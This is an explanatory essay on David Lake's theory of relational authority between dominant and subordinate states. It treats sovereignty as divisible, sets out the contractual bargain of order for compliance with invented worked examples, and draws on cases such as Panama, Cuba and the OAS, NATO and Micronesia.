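# Relational Authority: The Contract Between Dominant and Subordinate States

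## What authority between states means

In the study of international relations, relational authority is a right to command that one state acquires over another through a continuing exchange. The dominant state provides security and stable rules, and in return the subordinate state accepts commands on some part of its policy. David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed the concept over some three decades, mostly from the history of the United States and the countries under its protection. The concept conflicts with the starting assumption of most theory in the field, that sovereign states are formal equals and none has a right to command another.

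### Anarchy, and what does not follow from it

Scholars of international relations call the system of states anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states, not that the system is chaotic. Kenneth Waltz gave this assumption its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he wrote that between sovereign states "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey." He saw states as formal equals that differ in strength, in contrast to domestic politics, where some people and offices have authority over others. According to Lake's *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (2003), by the early 1980s most of the field took anarchy for granted and debated its consequences, above all whether it hinders cooperation.

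Lake accepts that the system as a whole is anarchic, which is close to a truism because there is no world government. He objects that scholars go on to assume that every relation within the system lacks authority too, and Lake (2007) begins the argument of *Escape from the State of Nature* with this objection. The assumption is a fallacy of division, which infers that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. For example, a town can have many employers even if no single one employs everybody.

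This logical objection shows that authority between two states is possible in an anarchic system. It does not show that any pair of states has such a relation.

Waltz also had a reply available, because he had conceded that real societies mix the two principles. He defined the structure of international politics by its major powers, which do not take orders from one another, so the relationship between the United States and Panama would not change his account. Lake answers that relationships of this kind also shape what the great powers do. He argues that the Soviet Union ruled Eastern Europe far more tightly than the United States led Western Europe, that Washington read this as proof of imperial ambition, and that a lighter Soviet hand might have made for a milder Cold War. He admits that this counterfactual is hard to evaluate, and it is more speculative than the evidence he draws from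 the history of the Americas.

### Power, coercion and authority

A driver stops when a robber steps into the road with a gun, and stops when a police officer raises a hand. Both the robber and the officer have power, because they can get the driver to do what they want. The robber uses coercion, getting his way by threat alone. The officer can also call on force, but she has authority because the driver thinks that she is entitled to stop cars and that a court may fairly fine anyone who speeds off.

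Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, defines political authority as rightful rule and breaks it down in the same way. The ruler has a right to issue certain commands, the ruled have a duty to comply if they can, and that duty gives the ruler a further right to punish those who do not. These rights and duties depend on collective acceptance. A command to "do this, or die," as he put it in 2003, has no authority, even if people reliably obey it.

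Lake allows that coercive power may stand behind the ruler's commands, often prominently, so long as the relation contains some legitimacy. The definition also makes the strength of authority measurable by how far a command can depart from what the subordinate would have preferred before the subordinate stops complying voluntarily. A ruler who can order only what people were going to do anyway has very little authority. No ruler has unlimited authority, since there is always some command that subordinates would defy.

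Relations between the United States and Latin America show how power differs from authority. In the early twentieth century the United States had the means to intervene in the small republics to its south. Under the Roosevelt Corollary to the Monroe Doctrine it also claimed the right to do so whenever it judged a neighbor guilty of "chronic wrongdoing." Lake points out that it was this claimed right that so troubled the small states, which could do little about American power but could deny any obligation to obey. Washington gave up the claim in the 1930s, under the Good Neighbor policy, although it had not become any weaker.

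The two wars over Iraq make a closer comparison. In 1990 Saudi Arabia invited American forces onto its territory. President George H. W. Bush then decided whether to negotiate, how to fight and when to begin, and announced his decisions to the Saudis and the other partners. The Saudis accepted this, though only within a multinational coalition that they hoped would constrain the United States, and Lake describes the result as something close to a protectorate. Before the 2003 war, American officials accused Iraq of "defying" the United States. Lake argues that children can defy their parents and workers their employers, but equals cannot defy one another, so the accusation presupposed a right to be obeyed. Many governments agreed that Iraq was in breach of United Nations resolutions but refused to grant the United States a right to replace its regime. The United States had the power to do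 so and went ahead, but this did not give it authority over Iraq because, on Lake's account, only the ruled can confer authority.

Acceptance is hard to observe. Where authority works well, the dominant state may not need to say anything, because subordinates guess its wishes and act on them. Authority becomes visible when someone challenges it, and by then, as Lake concedes, it has already begun to break down. Governments also have reasons to hide their subordination, as the Saudis did. Observers therefore see compliance, which prudent fear can also produce. Critics who regard these relations as domination start from this difficulty of telling acceptance from fear.

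### Authority from an office and authority from an exchange

Relations of authority between states seem possible, and at least some look real, but the field ruled them out. Lake blames the formal-legal idea of authority, in which an office or institution confers authority on its holder. His example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from film actor to governor, with all the rights and powers of the post, by winning a recall election permitted by California's constitution. The office existed before he did anything to earn it, and the law attached its authority to whoever won.

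If authority must come from a lawful institution, no state can have authority over another, because no such institution exists above states to grant it. This conclusion follows from the definition, so evidence about how states behave cannot change it.

Lake thinks the formal-legal idea of authority suits settled countries under the rule of law but is only one of several. His alternative, relational authority, arises from a continuing exchange and needs no prior law. He draws it from social contract theories of the state, anthropologists' work on how chiefs came to power, and sociology. In each, a ruler provides something people value, they comply with what the ruler needs in order to provide it, and the practice becomes an obligation.

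What the ruler provides is political order. Lake writes "social order" and borrows the definition from Hedley Bull, whose book *The Anarchical Society* (1977) is a classic of the field. It has three elements:

- security against violence that results in death or bodily harm
- an assurance that possession of property will not face constant or unlimited challenges
- an expectation that people will keep the promises and agreements they have made

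Lake proposes that a state can supply these goods to other states as well as to its own citizens, and in return can gain the right to issue the commands that the order requires. Both sides must understand that the dominant state is entitled to make certain demands and that the subordinate ought to meet them, but they need no written charter.

A governor who performs badly keeps his authority until his term ends or voters remove him, because that authority comes with the office. A dominant state holds no office that would preserve its authority if it stopped supplying order.

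### Sovereignty in pieces

A second obstacle is the belief that sovereignty is all or nothing. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius called it "a unity, in itself indivisible," and on that view a polity either is sovereign or is not a state. Yet Grotius himself noted many exceptions. One of the studies President Woodrow Wilson commissioned for the 1919 peace conference sorted polities with restricted sovereignty or colonial autonomy into ten types, including vassal states and neutralized states. Such labels became improper after 1945, but Stephen Krasner, a political scientist who specializes in these cases, showed that the restrictions continued through outside rules on how governments treat minorities, run their economies or manage their debts.

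Lake therefore treats sovereignty as a bundle of separate rights to decide. A state may lose the right to choose its allies and keep the right to set its taxes. States can also gain or lose these rights one at a time and very slowly. Most of the Australian colonies gained self-government in the 1850s, and the colonies federated in 1901, but Australia formally took control of its own constitution only in 1986.

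Hierarchy (a relation in which one state has authority over another) is a matter of degree because a dominant state can hold some rights over a subordinate without holding others. Lake numbers the things a subordinate might do from 1 to *n*. The dominant state may have authority over actions 1 to 5, while the subordinate decides actions 6 to *n* for itself. For instance, the dominant state might have the right to forbid an alliance with a third country but no right to demand help in a war. If its authority later extends to actions 1 to 8, the hierarchy has grown. At one extreme, the dominant state has authority over none of the subordinate's actions, and the relation is anarchic in the textbook sense. At the other, it has the right to regulate all of them.

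No agreement lists every action, so much depends on who decides the cases it leaves out. Lake calls the right to decide them residual rights of control, a term from the economics of contracts. Partners in an ordinary alliance promise each other a good deal, but each keeps the right to interpret its own promises. In an empire, that right belongs almost entirely to the ruling state.

Counting actions ignores differences in their importance. A state that must follow another into war but is otherwise free has given up control over only one action, yet it may have lost more independence than a state that defers on five minor trade matters. The count captures the breadth of authority and can differ from the 2003 measure, the gap between command and preference, which captures its depth.

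### The two scales

Lake places relations between pairs of states on two scales, one for security and one for economics. Each runs from no authority to a great deal of it. The Monroe Doctrine and Micronesia are his own examples; the other cases in the table are standard ones that fit his descriptions.

| Step | What the subordinate state cedes | Historical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security: diplomacy | Nothing | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War |
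| Security: sphere of influence | The right to cooperate on security with outside powers | Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine |
| Security: protectorate | Control over its foreign affairs | The Federated States of Micronesia, under the United States, after 1986 |
| Economics: market exchange | Nothing | American grain sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s |
| Economics: economic zone | Market privileges for the dominant state alone, or a currency pegged to the dominant state's | Argentina, which fixed its peso to the dollar in 1991 |
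| Economics: dependency | Control over its external economic policy, through a common tariff or the use of the dominant state's money | Panama, which has used the dollar since 1904 |

The security scale continues past the protectorate. In an informal empire, such as the Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe, the dominant state also controls domestic matters that bear on security, but the subordinate still deals with other countries as a state. In a formal empire, the subordinate can no longer do so. The economic scale ends in full economic union. The European Union approaches this, with a common institution rather than a single state as the dominant party. Lake allows for that possibility on every scale.

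The relationship between two states can be more hierarchical on one scale than on the other. Lake notes that American security relations with Saudi Arabia became fairly hierarchical after 1991 while economic relations did not, and that research on Russia and the other former Soviet republics suggested the reverse.

The economic scale fits the definition of authority less well than the security scale does. In Lake's view, citizens who adopt the dollar grant the United States authority over their monetary policy. But the Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the American economy and issues no orders to Panama. Panama certainly depends on the Federal Reserve's decisions, though it is much less clear that the relationship involves command and duty. The same doubt applies to Argentina's peg, which Argentina enacted by its own law.

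### Where the account came from

Lake built the account in stages, and the word "authority" came to carry more of it as he went:

- In 1996, *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* ranked security relations from alliance to empire by who holds the residual rights of control.
- In 1999, the book *Entangling Relations* applied that ranking to American foreign policy in the twentieth century.
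- In 2007, *Escape from the State of Nature* added relational authority, and reported that subordinate states spend less of their income on defense.
- In 2009, the book *Hierarchy in International Relations* gave the full theory, with measures of American hierarchy in security and economics.
- In 2024, Lake, in *Indirect Rule*, turned to the allied groups inside subordinate states that adopt the dominant state's policies in exchange for its support.

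Other scholars use "hierarchy" more loosely. Mattern and Zarakol, in *Hierarchies in World Politics*, distinguish a narrow sense, legitimate authority, from a broad one that covers any organized inequality. Lake uses the narrow sense, and his argument against Waltz depends on it. Waltz never denied that states are unequal, so a hierarchy that meant only rank or wealth would not challenge his theory. *Beyond anarchy* (2018) similarly argues that only one kind of vertical ranking, governance hierarchy, really challenges the view that states exist under anarchy.

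Scholars who agree that authority between states exists understand it in several ways, one of which is as a contract. Kustermans and Horemans, in *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (2021), discuss this view alongside authority as domination, impression and consecration.

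## The contractual view: order in return for compliance

On the contractual view, a dominant state earns its right to command by being useful to subordinate states. *Rightful Rules* (Lake 2010) states the idea in its most general form, as a contract between any governor and any community. Its cases are the United States and the Caribbean states, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its members, and the agencies that rate the credit of companies and governments.

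### What each side gives

The most visible service a dominant state provides is protection from attack. The dominant state also keeps the peace among its subordinates. Two neighbors under the same protector each know that it restrains the other, so they can argue forcefully over a border without much fear of war. Lake adds that when one power enforces the rules of exchange for several states, they can trade with less fear of depending on a partner who cheats.

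Lake expects the dominant state to leave its commitments a little vague, while helping often enough that subordinates believe they gain on average. If it promised to rescue every subordinate in every crisis, a government could provoke its neighbors and leave others to deal with the consequences, a problem economists call moral hazard. Protection can also restrain the protected state. American troops near the border between the two Koreas ensured that the United States would be involved in any war the North began, and in the early Cold War they also held back the South.

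In return for order, the subordinate gives up some of its rights. It may give up the right to ally with other great powers, or let foreign troops operate from its soil. A state that hosts bases can be drawn into its protector's wars, as Saudi Arabia was in 1991, when American forces attacked Iraq from Saudi territory and Iraq fired missiles at Saudi Arabia. How much a subordinate gives up varies widely and needs a separate explanation.

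The subordinate also gives recognition, which is very valuable to the dominant state because it would otherwise have to buy or force each act of compliance.

### A contract without a text

Lake draws on contractual theories of the state, and two of the works he cites explain most of what he means by a contract. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), the economic historian Douglass North described a ruler who trades protection and justice for revenue. One specialist can protect a territory more cheaply than households can protect themselves, so total income rises and the ruler can take a share. The ruler wants as much revenue as he can get, and he limits what he takes mainly because his subjects might turn to a rival who offers the same services for less.

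In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi asked why people pay taxes that they could often evade. She called their behavior quasi-voluntary compliance because they choose to pay, although the state can punish those it catches not paying. They continue to pay as long as they believe that the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too.

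Lake applies this reasoning to relations between states. In place of revenue, the dominant state gets control over parts of another state's policy, and the rival supplier is another great power.

In this literature a contract is an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that each party does best to continue for as long as the other does. It need not be signed, and North's subjects and Levi's taxpayers signed nothing. A treaty may record part of the pattern, but the pattern can exist without one. Lake notes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel are in practice allies of the United States, although they have no formal alliance with it.

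Economists call an agreement a relational contract when no court can enforce it and the parties keep it because they value the relationship more than what they could gain by cheating once. According to the profile *David A Lake Master Builder*, Lake pioneered the use of this idea in political science, in work ranging from trade to state-building.

A contract in Lake's sense requires only that each side prefer the arrangement to its alternative. The two sides need not be equal, though the word may suggest it. Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, finds that Lake's later work convincingly shows that the international institutions founded after 1945 expressed inequality and did not come from a contract among equals.

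### The two conditions

Two inequalities capture when each side takes part. The reasoning follows Lake, but the symbols are a simplification and not his own. The subordinate accepts if

V − S ≥ U

where V is the value it places on the order, S is the value of the rights it cedes, and U is its outside option, meaning what it would get if it refused or left. The dominant state supplies order if

G − C ≥ 0

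where G is its gain from the subordinate's compliance and C is the cost of supplying the order and of restraining itself. Self-restraint counts as a cost because a dominant state that keeps its promises passes up chances to exploit its partners.

S and G need not be equal. A harbor may matter little to the country that owns it and a great deal to a navy that must cross an ocean. Bargains are easiest to strike over rights like this, which the subordinate state loses little by giving up and the dominant state values highly.

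The following numbers are invented to illustrate the conditions. Let V = 12, S = 5, U = 4, G = 6 and C = 3. The subordinate gets 12 − 5 = 7 inside the arrangement and 4 outside it. The dominant state gets 6 − 3 = 3. Both take part because each is 3 better off than it would be without the other. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Subordinate: V − S against U | Dominant state: G − C | Outcome |
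| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 7 against 4 | 3 | The arrangement holds |
| Protection becomes less reliable, and V falls to 8 | 3 against 4 | 3 | The subordinate leaves |
| A rival power makes a better offer, and U rises to 8 | 7 against 8 | 3 | The subordinate leaves, unless S falls to 4 or less |
| Order becomes expensive, and C rises to 7 | 7 against 4 | −1 | The dominant state withdraws |

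The conditions limit the bargain but do not determine how the gains are divided. In the base case, the dominant state could demand more until S reached 8, and the subordinate would still do at least as well by staying. The inequalities also take U as given, although a dominant state can sometimes make the subordinate's alternatives worse. This is the critics' main complaint when they call these relations domination.

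Both sides gain from the arrangement, but either can still cheat. If the subordinate accepts a year of protection and ignores every command, it gets the full 12 that year. If the dominant state then ends the arrangement, the subordinate gets 4 in every later year instead of the 7 it would get by complying. Let *d* be the weight the subordinate gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. Complying forever is worth 7/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 12 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is worth at least as much as cheating only if *d* is at least 5/8.

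The dominant state faces the same temptation. It could take a year of compliance and supply nothing, gaining 6 once and zero afterward, or it could keep its side and gain 3 every year. It does at least as well by delivering only if its own *d* is 1/2 or more. With these numbers, the exchange is an equilibrium if both parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, but it may fail if one is a government that expects to fall within months.

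Relational authority lasts only while both sides gain. In the monetary system that the United States led after the Second World War, the dominant state failed to keep its side of the contract. Western European governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and Washington promised to exchange the dollars they held for gold, which limited how much it could spend and print. By 1975 it had abandoned the fixed rates, which Lake attributes largely to domestic politics and economics. The United States lost its economic authority over Western Europe as a result, but its troops stayed and it kept its authority over security.

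Lake's article *International Legitimacy Lost?* (2018) applies similar reasoning to the present. He argues that American interests have been diverging from those of the closest allies for decades, and that a populist and nationalist coalition at home has challenged the internationalist one that had prevailed since 1945. This divergence lowers what allies get from American order (V), and the new coalition doubts that the returns to the United States (G) cover the costs (C). Lake regards President Donald Trump as a manifestation of these challenges, not their cause.

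### From advantage to duty

Both conditions describe benefits, but benefiting from something does not by itself create a duty to obey. Someone who buys bread every morning benefits from the bakery but does not owe it obedience. Lake has to explain why repeated compliance becomes an obligation.

Much of the explanation is the order that the dominant state supplies. Order exists only while most people follow its rules, so anyone who values it has a reason to follow them and to want others to do the same. People also arrange their affairs around the order. For example, a state that trusts its protector cuts its army and opens its economy to trade, so it would lose heavily if the order collapsed.

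Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948. Some days later, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua, and Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body founded earlier that year. The OAS sent a commission and helped to end the fighting. A country without an army relies on other states keeping the rules for its safety, so it could hardly treat its own compliance as optional.

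The subordinate state's duty to comply covers only the commands needed to maintain the order. A command to award a contract to a particular company would fall outside the bargain unless the dominant state could connect it to security, property or promises. The dominant state has an incentive to claim such connections, and because the terms are unwritten, the two sides will sometimes disagree about what the order requires.

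Philosophers have long argued about whether benefits create duties. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended a principle of fair play, under which people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe their share of the burdens. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected with the example of neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He thought a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts has no duty to give up a day when the neighbors assign him a turn. His objection seems to apply to states that never asked for protection but receive it because of their location.

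Lake can accept the objection and keep most of his argument, because his claim is about what people come to believe. If citizens and governments in subordinate states regard compliance as an obligation and act on it, authority exists as a social fact, whether or not a philosopher would endorse the obligation.

The drawback of this reply is that the argument then depends entirely on evidence about beliefs. Lake prefers to cite behavior that self-interest does not easily explain. His main example is that nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, though they had few or no troops to contribute and often nothing immediate at stake.

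The example holds better for some countries than for others. Nine Central American and Caribbean republics declared war within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, before they could have known what they would gain by it. Several South American governments waited until February 1945, when declaring war had become a condition for attending the conference that founded the United Nations. In the First World War, Argentina, Chile and Mexico stayed neutral. The quickest to follow were the states closest to the United States and most dependent on it, which fits Lake's theory, but these states also had the most to fear from refusing.

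### The right to punish

Lake's definition of authority pairs the duty to comply with a right to punish, since a rule that anyone may break without consequence is closer to advice. Rulers also have a practical reason to punish. In Levi's account, taxpayers pay as long as they believe others do, so a ruler who tolerates evasion weakens compliance even among people who had no intention of evading.

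In the worked example, a subordinate that ignored commands for a year gained 12 instead of 7. A penalty of more than 5 would leave it worse off for disobeying even in that first year, so the arrangement could include governments that care very little about the future. Penalties do not replace the gains from order, because a subordinate that gets less than its outside option has reason to leave however well the dominant state punishes disobedience.

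Punishment in this sense differs from ordinary retaliation because other parties accept it as a response to a broken rule. It need not involve force, and in *Rightful Rules* Lake argues that the field has defined enforcement too narrowly as violence. For example, when a WTO member loses a trade dispute and refuses to change its policy, the organization can authorize the winner to raise tariffs against it, up to roughly the value of the harm. The WTO has no tariffs or police of its own. The penalty works because the other members regard the authorized tariffs as lawful and would regard the same tariffs without authorization as a violation.

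Credit rating agencies are a less convincing case. A downgrade hurts a government by raising the interest it pays, but lenders may simply be reacting to information about risk. Showing that the agency has issued a command that the government had a duty to obey requires a further argument.

### Legitimacy from a group

In a review of Lake's 2009 book, James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, sums up the theory as two states agreeing that one will accept the other's authority for their mutual benefit. The summary fits the two inequalities but omits Lake's claim that authority never rests on a relationship between a ruler and a single subject, which matters most when someone disobeys.

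Lake relies on the political theorist Richard Flathman, who argued that rulers cannot sustain coercion for long unless most members of a community accept the rules that the coerced reject. If a dominant state's only subordinate rejected its commands, nobody would accept its right to issue them, and any punishment would be purely coercive. If one of twenty subordinates refused, the other nineteen could still regard the rule as binding and the penalty as deserved.

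Within a country, citizens who voted against a tax still have to pay it because enough of their fellow citizens accept the government's right to collect it. Lake applies this reasoning to relations between states in two ways. Within the subordinate state, a policy such as hosting foreign bases binds the citizens who oppose it. Among states, the community is the set of subordinates in a region, and once a critical mass of them accepts the dominant state's role, the dominant state can discipline a subordinate that does not.

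Disciplining a state also takes less effort when other states help. At a 2015 discussion in Beijing, Lake and the other panelists argued that leading countries use their power most efficiently when supportive states act with them. An embargo by one country is easy to evade, but a neighbor of the target that joins it closes off a route.

Lake's main cases come from the OAS. In April 1965 a revolt broke out in the Dominican Republic to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown two years earlier. President Lyndon Johnson sent in American troops to restore stability and keep the left from taking power. Within days the OAS created an Inter-American Peace Force, and several weeks later a Brazilian general took command of the combined operation. The Latin American contingent was small, less than 14 percent of the American one at its peak, but Lake considers it important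 as a symbol. It made the American invasion a regional mission, so Dominicans who resisted it were also resisting other Latin American governments.

The support was narrower than this account suggests. The OAS approved the force by 14 votes to 5, the bare two-thirds majority it needed, with Mexico and Chile among those opposed. Washington had also landed its troops before asking for approval. The vote therefore shows that a majority of governments would ratify what the United States had done, but not that they had recognized its right to do it.

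Cuba is the clearer example of discipline, because its government had rejected American authority altogether. In Lake's account the other members of the OAS supported the United States at each step:

- In January 1962 they declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against.
- In October 1962, during the missile crisis, they voted unanimously for a quarantine of the island.
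- In 1964 they made sanctions mandatory on all trade except food and medicine, and required members to break off diplomatic relations.

The quarantine vote gave the United States a legal argument for stopping ships, which naval power could not provide. A blockade is normally an act of war, and the State Department's lawyers based their case on the regional decision instead of on self-defense.

The governments were more divided when disciplining a member would burden them. At the January 1962 meeting the declaration about ideology passed easily, but a resolution to exclude Cuba's government from the OAS got exactly the 14 votes it needed, and six governments abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, later recounted that the United States secured Haiti's vote by agreeing to resume aid for an airport. Four members voted against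 the 1964 sanctions, and Mexico never broke relations with Havana. Mexico suffered no serious penalty, so the duty to comply was evidently looser than a mandatory resolution implies.

The group could also withdraw its approval, as the OAS did when it lifted the mandatory sanctions against Cuba in 1975. The United States tightened its own sanctions again from 1981, and the OAS did not follow. American measures continued for decades, but from then on they relied on American power without the region's endorsement.

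Lake concludes from Cuba that a dominant state's authority can survive, in a weakened form, where most people in the subordinate state reject it, because similar states nearby still confer it. This fits awkwardly with his principle that only the ruled can confer authority, since the governments that legitimated the punishment of Cuba did not bear it. The OAS had also excluded the Cuban government two years before it imposed the sanctions, so Cuba was unlike a taxpayer who loses a vote but belongs to the community that held it. The votes are better evidence that the United States had authority over the states that joined in than that it kept any over Cuba.

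It also matters which group of states approves. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, Lake points out, it sought and received support from the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States, a small body of Grenada's neighbors. The United Nations General Assembly deplored the same invasion by 108 votes to 9. Lake says that the relevant community consists of states that share a region or otherwise identify with one another. This definition favors the neighbors' judgment, but it allows a dominant state some choice of audience.

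### Why such orders cluster by region

If a dominant state needs several subordinates to confer legitimacy, we would expect them to be near one another, and Lake gives two further reasons to expect this. The first is that order spills over borders. Protecting one state from an aggressive neighbor also protects others within the aggressor's reach, whether or not they cede anything.

This creates a problem for the dominant state. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a neighbor of the subordinate already enjoys 9 of the 12 units of order for free. Joining would give it only 12 − 5 = 7, so it prefers to stay outside. The dominant state can then announce that it will side with the subordinate in any dispute between the two. If this reduces the value of staying outside to 6, joining becomes the better choice. Lake describes this tactic and adds that, at the extreme, the dominant state can threaten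 direct coercion. Accepting is still rational for the neighbor, but partly because the dominant state made refusal worse.

The United States faced this problem in Europe after 1945. Defending West Germany against the Soviet Union also shielded the countries to its west, and the limits on West German sovereignty protected those countries from Germany. American officials feared that the Europeans would accept this protection and leave the cost to the United States, so they extended both the defense commitment and American authority to the whole region through the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The United States could also threaten to rearm Germany on its own if Germany's neighbors did not cooperate, which gave it strong bargaining leverage.

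The other reason is that a state needs ships, aircraft and local bases to protect or police distant countries, and it pays most of that cost for the first country. The United States used its bases in Panama to resupply the Contra rebels in Nicaragua during the 1980s and to overthrow Panama's own ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989. A base in Central America is no use in Northeast Asia, so the savings stop at some distance and the effect is regional instead of global.

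In the worked example, suppose that 2 of the 3 units of cost pay for ships and bases and only 1 is specific to the subordinate. Adding a second subordinate raises the total cost to 4, so the average falls from 3 to 2. The dominant state can then accept 5 from each instead of 6 and still gain 3 from each. Lake expects it to pass on some of the savings as the hierarchy grows, by asking each subordinate for less of its sovereignty or by supplying more order in return for the same amount. Subordinates also legitimate the dominant state's rule in each other's eyes, so a regional order strengthens itself once it exists.

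Lake checked the prediction against measures of American hierarchy from 1950 to 2000, which he built from troop deployments, alliances, ties to the dollar and dependence on American trade. American authority clearly clustered by region. The United States had some authority over nearly every country in the Western Hemisphere and a good deal in Western Europe during the Cold War. In South Asia, southern Africa and the former Soviet Union, its security hierarchy was close to zero throughout the period. Of the 13 countries that by 2000 had adopted the dollar or tied their currencies rigidly to it, eight were in Central America or the Caribbean.

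He then compared these levels with how peaceful each region was, using a classification by the regional security scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They classify North America and Western Europe, which had the most American hierarchy, as security communities, where states no longer expect to use force against one another. They classify South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa, which had little American hierarchy, as regions where states still feared war. The former Soviet states had a partial security regime under Russian dominance, which Lake treats as support for his theory because it does not require the dominant state to be American.

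Lake compares the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil with that between India and Pakistan. Both pairs are large neighbors with a history of suspicion, but only Argentina and Brazil learned to regulate their conflicts. He attributes the difference partly to the American sphere of influence, which kept other great powers out of South American disputes.

Hierarchy did not prevent all wars between subordinates. El Salvador and Honduras, both in the region where American authority was strongest, fought a war in July 1969. It lasted about four days before the OAS arranged a ceasefire, and El Salvador withdrew its troops after the organization threatened sanctions. This is roughly what Lake predicts, since he claims only that disputes among subordinates are less likely to escalate.

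The regional comparison has weaknesses that Lake partly concedes. It covers only eight regions, and the two most peaceful were also rich, democratic and closely linked by trade, any of which could explain the peace. When he adds variables for region to his statistical models, the separate effect of hierarchy is usually no longer significant. He reasonably attributes this to the difficulty of separating the effects of hierarchy and region when the two overlap, but this also means that the data cannot rule out some other regional cause.

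Southeast Asia is the main anomaly. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) developed a fairly peaceful order largely outside American hierarchy, mostly after the United States had withdrawn from Vietnam, although Lake notes that this order weakened in the late 1990s. Western Europe is also hard to explain, because its states did not go back to preparing for war with one another even though American economic authority there had vanished by the early 1970s and security authority declined after 1991. Lake allows for this by describing such regions as hierarchies "at least in their early stages if not beyond." Western Europe may have needed a dominant state to start its peace but not to keep it.

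## Why some subordinates cede more than others

France and the Federated States of Micronesia have both relied on American protection, but Micronesia ceded much more authority to the United States. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. Micronesia, a country of small islands in the western Pacific, gave the United States the right to keep every other country's forces out of its territory. Both countries gained from American order, so the gain alone cannot explain the difference. Lake looks for the explanation in the economics of the firm.

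### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

Lake treats a state as a firm that produces security. A car maker that needs brakes can make them, buy them from an independent supplier, or take the supplier over. A state can likewise defend itself alone, join an alliance of equals, or cooperate through hierarchy. In *Entangling Relations*, Lake uses these options to explain why the United States refused European commitments after the First World War and accepted them after the Second.

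The form of cooperation between states matters only if cooperating saves them resources. In the late 1940s, American bombers could reach Soviet targets far more easily from British airfields than from Kansas, so working with Britain was cheaper than working alone. Whether such cooperation becomes an alliance or a hierarchy depends on the balance between two costs, which Lake compared in 1996.

The expected cost of opportunism is the chance that a partner will exploit the relationship, multiplied by the damage if it does. A subordinate can close a base during a crisis, provoke a neighbor and then call for help, or demand more once the dominant state has no alternative. Hierarchy lowers the chance of opportunism by removing decisions that the subordinate could use to do harm. For example, a state that has ceded the right to choose its allies cannot easily threaten to change sides.

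Governance costs are what the dominant state spends to monitor the subordinate, reward it for what it gives up, discipline it when it disobeys, and restrain itself. These costs rise with the number of decisions the dominant state controls. An ally that makes its own policy needs little supervision, but a government that carries out a foreign power's unpopular policies needs money and sometimes soldiers. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union sent its army into Hungary to crush a revolt.

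On this theory, a dominant state takes more control as long as the extra control prevents more opportunism than it costs to exercise.

### Assets that cannot move

The damage from opportunism depends mostly on what the dominant state has at stake. An asset is specific to a relationship if it would lose much of its value outside that relationship. Naval bases, canals and pipelines are highly specific, while a warship is not very specific because it can sail to another port. Once a state has built a pipeline across a neighbor's territory, the neighbor can demand higher fees because the owner cannot move the pipe. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

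The economist Oliver Williamson predicted that when two companies deal with each other often and depend on assets specific to their relationship, one will end up governing the other, as Hendrik Spruyt summarizes in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009). Lake applies this idea to states.

The United States protected itself against hold-up in Panama before it built the canal. The 1903 treaty gave it a strip of land ten miles wide, in perpetuity, with the powers it would have "if it were the sovereign." It then spent about $375 million on the canal. Spending that much would have been reckless if it had expected to renegotiate every few years.

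These invented numbers show how expected losses from cheating combine with governance costs. Suppose the chance that a partner cheats is 50 percent in an alliance, 20 percent in a protectorate, 10 percent in an informal empire and 5 percent in a formal empire. Governance costs, in the same order, are 1, 4, 9 and 16. Each cell gives the chance of cheating times the loss, plus the governance costs.

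| Loss if the partner cheats | Alliance | Protectorate | Informal empire | Formal empire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (warships that can use another port) | **5** | 5.6 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| 40 (a large base with few substitutes) | 21 | **12** | 13 | 18 |
| 100 (a canal with no substitute) | 51 | 24 | **19** | 21 |

The cheapest form, in bold, is more hierarchical when the loss is larger. Formal empire is never the cheapest here because it costs much more to run than informal empire and prevents only slightly more cheating.

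If cooperating saves the dominant state 25 compared with working alone, all three cases are worth pursuing. But if local resistance triples the governance costs, the cheapest arrangement for the canal is a protectorate at 32. That is more than the 25 saved, so the dominant state does better without a canal.

Resistance of this kind helps to explain why empires became rare. Spruyt observes that France's attempt to hold Algeria cost far more than Britain's effort to keep Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island that Britain leased to the United States for a base. Algeria had some ten million people and an armed independence movement. Diego Garcia had a small population, which Britain removed between 1968 and 1973. Governing the island was cheap partly because the burden fell on the islanders, whose losses the dominant state's calculation leaves out.

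### What the agreement leaves out

Dominant states usually negotiate for particular ports, airfields and radar stations rather than acquire a whole protectorate, and the agreements may run for decades. *Contracting States* (2009), a book by Spruyt and the political scientist Alexander Cooley, applies the economic theory of incomplete contracts to these deals.

A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Spruyt argues that nobody can write one for a long relationship because the parties cannot foresee everything, bargaining over remote possibilities takes a lot of time and effort, and an outside judge could not verify some terms. The agreement therefore leaves gaps, and whoever holds the residual rights of control decides how to fill them. In Spruyt's example, one state gives another residual rights over some territory so that the second can extract oil.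 If the territory later proves useful as an airfield, the state that holds those rights gets the airfield too.

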